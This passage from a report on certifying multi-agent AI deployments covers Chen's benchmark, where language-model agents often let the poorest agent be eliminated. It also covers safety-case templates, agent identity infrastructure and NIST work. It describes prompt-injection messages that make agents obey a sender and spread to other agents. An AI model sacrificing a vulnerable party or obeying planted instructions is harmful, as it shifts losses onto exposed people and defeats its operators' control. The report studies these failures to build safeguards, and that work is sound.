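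The certifier has to know when a model has been updated. In the experiment with 25 models, most requests went to a general model name rather than a dated version, so a provider could have replaced the model without notice. Such a replacement leaves the mechanism uncertified under Dube's definition.

### Testing the rules instead of the agents

Changing one rule can also make a deployment unsafe, even if the agents stay the same. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, measured the effect of a single rule in a game. Three copies of a language model divide 12 units of resources and have up to three rounds to contribute a required total to a common fund. The rule under test determines whom the game eliminates after the first and second rounds. If the fund is still short after the third, the game eliminates everyone who remains. Elimination represents losses such as a shutdown or a cut in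 an agent's budget.

Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 required totals to make 228 situations. Each was run with five rules and seven models, for 33,924 games in total. The prompts differed only in the passage that stated the rule. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated under each rule. The last column shows how often a poorest agent was eliminated under the rule that targets it.

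| Model | Nobody until the end | One at random | One by vote | The poorest | The richest | Poorest eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 41 |
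| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 63 |

Changing the rule alone moved the average by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a certificate for a rule has to list the models it covers. Eliminating the poorest was never clearly the safest rule for any model in the 228 situations.

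The danger of that rule is clearest when the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10 in total. If nobody contributes in the first round, the game eliminates the agent with 1 unit. The other two still hold 11 and can contribute later, so they lose nothing by letting it be eliminated. A cooperative equilibrium that keeps this agent in the game may exist, but the models often didn't play it. A certifier who checked only that a good equilibrium exists would have approved the rule.

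Chen also tested GPT-5.1 in 17 situations after removing the sentence that named the target. In one-round games, elimination of the poorest fell from 81% to 22%, although the game still applied the same rule. In three-round games it fell only from 87% to 65%, because the agents often worked out the rule from the first elimination. Chen concludes that naming a target causes the targeting. However, removing the name also removed information, since an agent that doesn't know whom the rule eliminates cannot plan to sacrifice that agent. When the prompt kept the information but dropped the dramatic wording, the rate stayed high, at 84%, which fits this simpler explanation. Under either explanation, a certificate should include the exact text that the agents receive about the rules.

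Chen turns the method into a template for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The group fails, or shifts its losses onto an exposed member, because of how the rule interacts with these models |
| Claims | The certifier has measured the situation, fixed the model versions and classified the rule; failures and exploitation in trials stay below set limits; someone monitors the remaining risks |
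| Evidence | Trials of the candidate rules with the deployment's own agents and resources |
| Conditions that undermine the case | Hidden communication, collusion, larger coalitions, updated models, changed prompts, changing resources, hostile framing, or a deployment that differs from the trials |
| Monitoring | Watch whether losses keep falling on the same kind of agent; certify again after a change to the model, prompt, rule or software that coordinates the agents |

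The benchmark's results are not certificates for real deployments. The agents could not talk to each other outside the game, and Chen played each combination of situation, rule and model only four to six times. If a combination had no failures in six games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

### Who could issue and enforce certificates

A developer can test its own agent but not the group, because no participant can inspect the other organisations' agents or copy them into a test environment. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They propose that the rules of a shared environment require everyone to take part in joint tests. Without joint tests, an organisation can test against counterparties it builds itself, but the result depends on its guesses about the real ones.

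The operator of the shared service is well placed to organise the tests and to refuse agents without a valid certificate. It is less suited to being the only judge. For example, a marketplace that earns a percentage of every sale may gain when sellers' agents keep prices high. An outside auditor could issue the certificate, and the operator could enforce it.

Users can change an agent after it is certified, which makes enforcement harder. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that two users' copies of the same agent may behave differently because they may have different tools, memories and histories. Certifying the developer achieves little if many users modify and run their own agents. A certificate should apply to one *agent instance*, meaning an agent as set up for a particular user, and it may become less reliable the longer that instance runs.

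Chan and colleagues describe three pieces of infrastructure that could support this. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Certification systems issue, check and revoke claims about the agent. An agent ID identifies the instance and can carry its certificates, so a service can suspend one agent without blocking every agent built on the same model. The user's name can stay private, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal reason.

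It is still unclear how a service can tell that a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. A user could log in with a certified agent and then let another program make the requests. Signed logs help afterwards, but Reid and colleagues note that a signature shows only that a participant vouched for its record, which may still be false. This problem matters less for the repaired service's certificate, because a user who swaps A for another program cannot starve B.

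A certificate can also do harm by making people trust an agent that nobody has properly checked. Chan and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to verify some properties, and that certifiers may be incompetent or serve the firms they certify. Their example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from the seal. A certifier of agents could make it harder to issue unearned certificates by publishing its tests, its failure rate and every certificate it revokes.

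### What standards bodies ask for

No requirement for a claim based on Nash equilibrium or any other stability concept appears in published descriptions, up to late October 2026, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) work on agents. European rules, international standards or marketplace terms might contain one.

NIST is still working on the earlier problem of identifying agents. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims for voluntary, industry-led guidelines, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), asked companies how to identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI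 Agents* (2026) reports that in August a US intelligence official said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

NIST followed with ten design principles in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the main requirements: every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, its access is limited and revocable, and it cannot alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The principles would provide some of what an equilibrium certificate needs, such as reliable versions and logs, but they cover what each agent may do rather than how a group of agents will behave.

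### When to require a worst-case guarantee

An equilibrium claim does not cover an agent that acts against its own objective, so it is the wrong kind of assurance for any harm that one such agent could cause. An attacker can make an agent act this way. Reid and colleagues describe messages with hidden instructions that make an agent obey the sender and pass the message on to other agents. They cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions.

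Even rare failures matter when there are many agents. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 63%. An attack that spreads from agent to agent is worse, because the failures are no longer independent and a certificate that tolerates one faulty agent may not cover them.

The certifier can require different properties for different harms. If A and B take turns on a booking service, someone can usually fix a missed booking, so an equilibrium claim may be enough. An unauthorised payment may be impossible to recover, so the formula G ¬unauthorised_payment should hold on every run, whatever the agents do. The operator can achieve this by having the payment software reject any charge that the cardholder has not approved. Certifying that an agent would never attempt such a charge is much harder, and Chan and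 colleagues doubt that anyone can give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

In open environments, where the other agents and their owners are unknown, Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. One way to operate there is to give an agent so few tools that nobody can use it to cause serious harm. The restriction makes the agent less useful, so the certifier should reserve this standard for harms that justify the loss.
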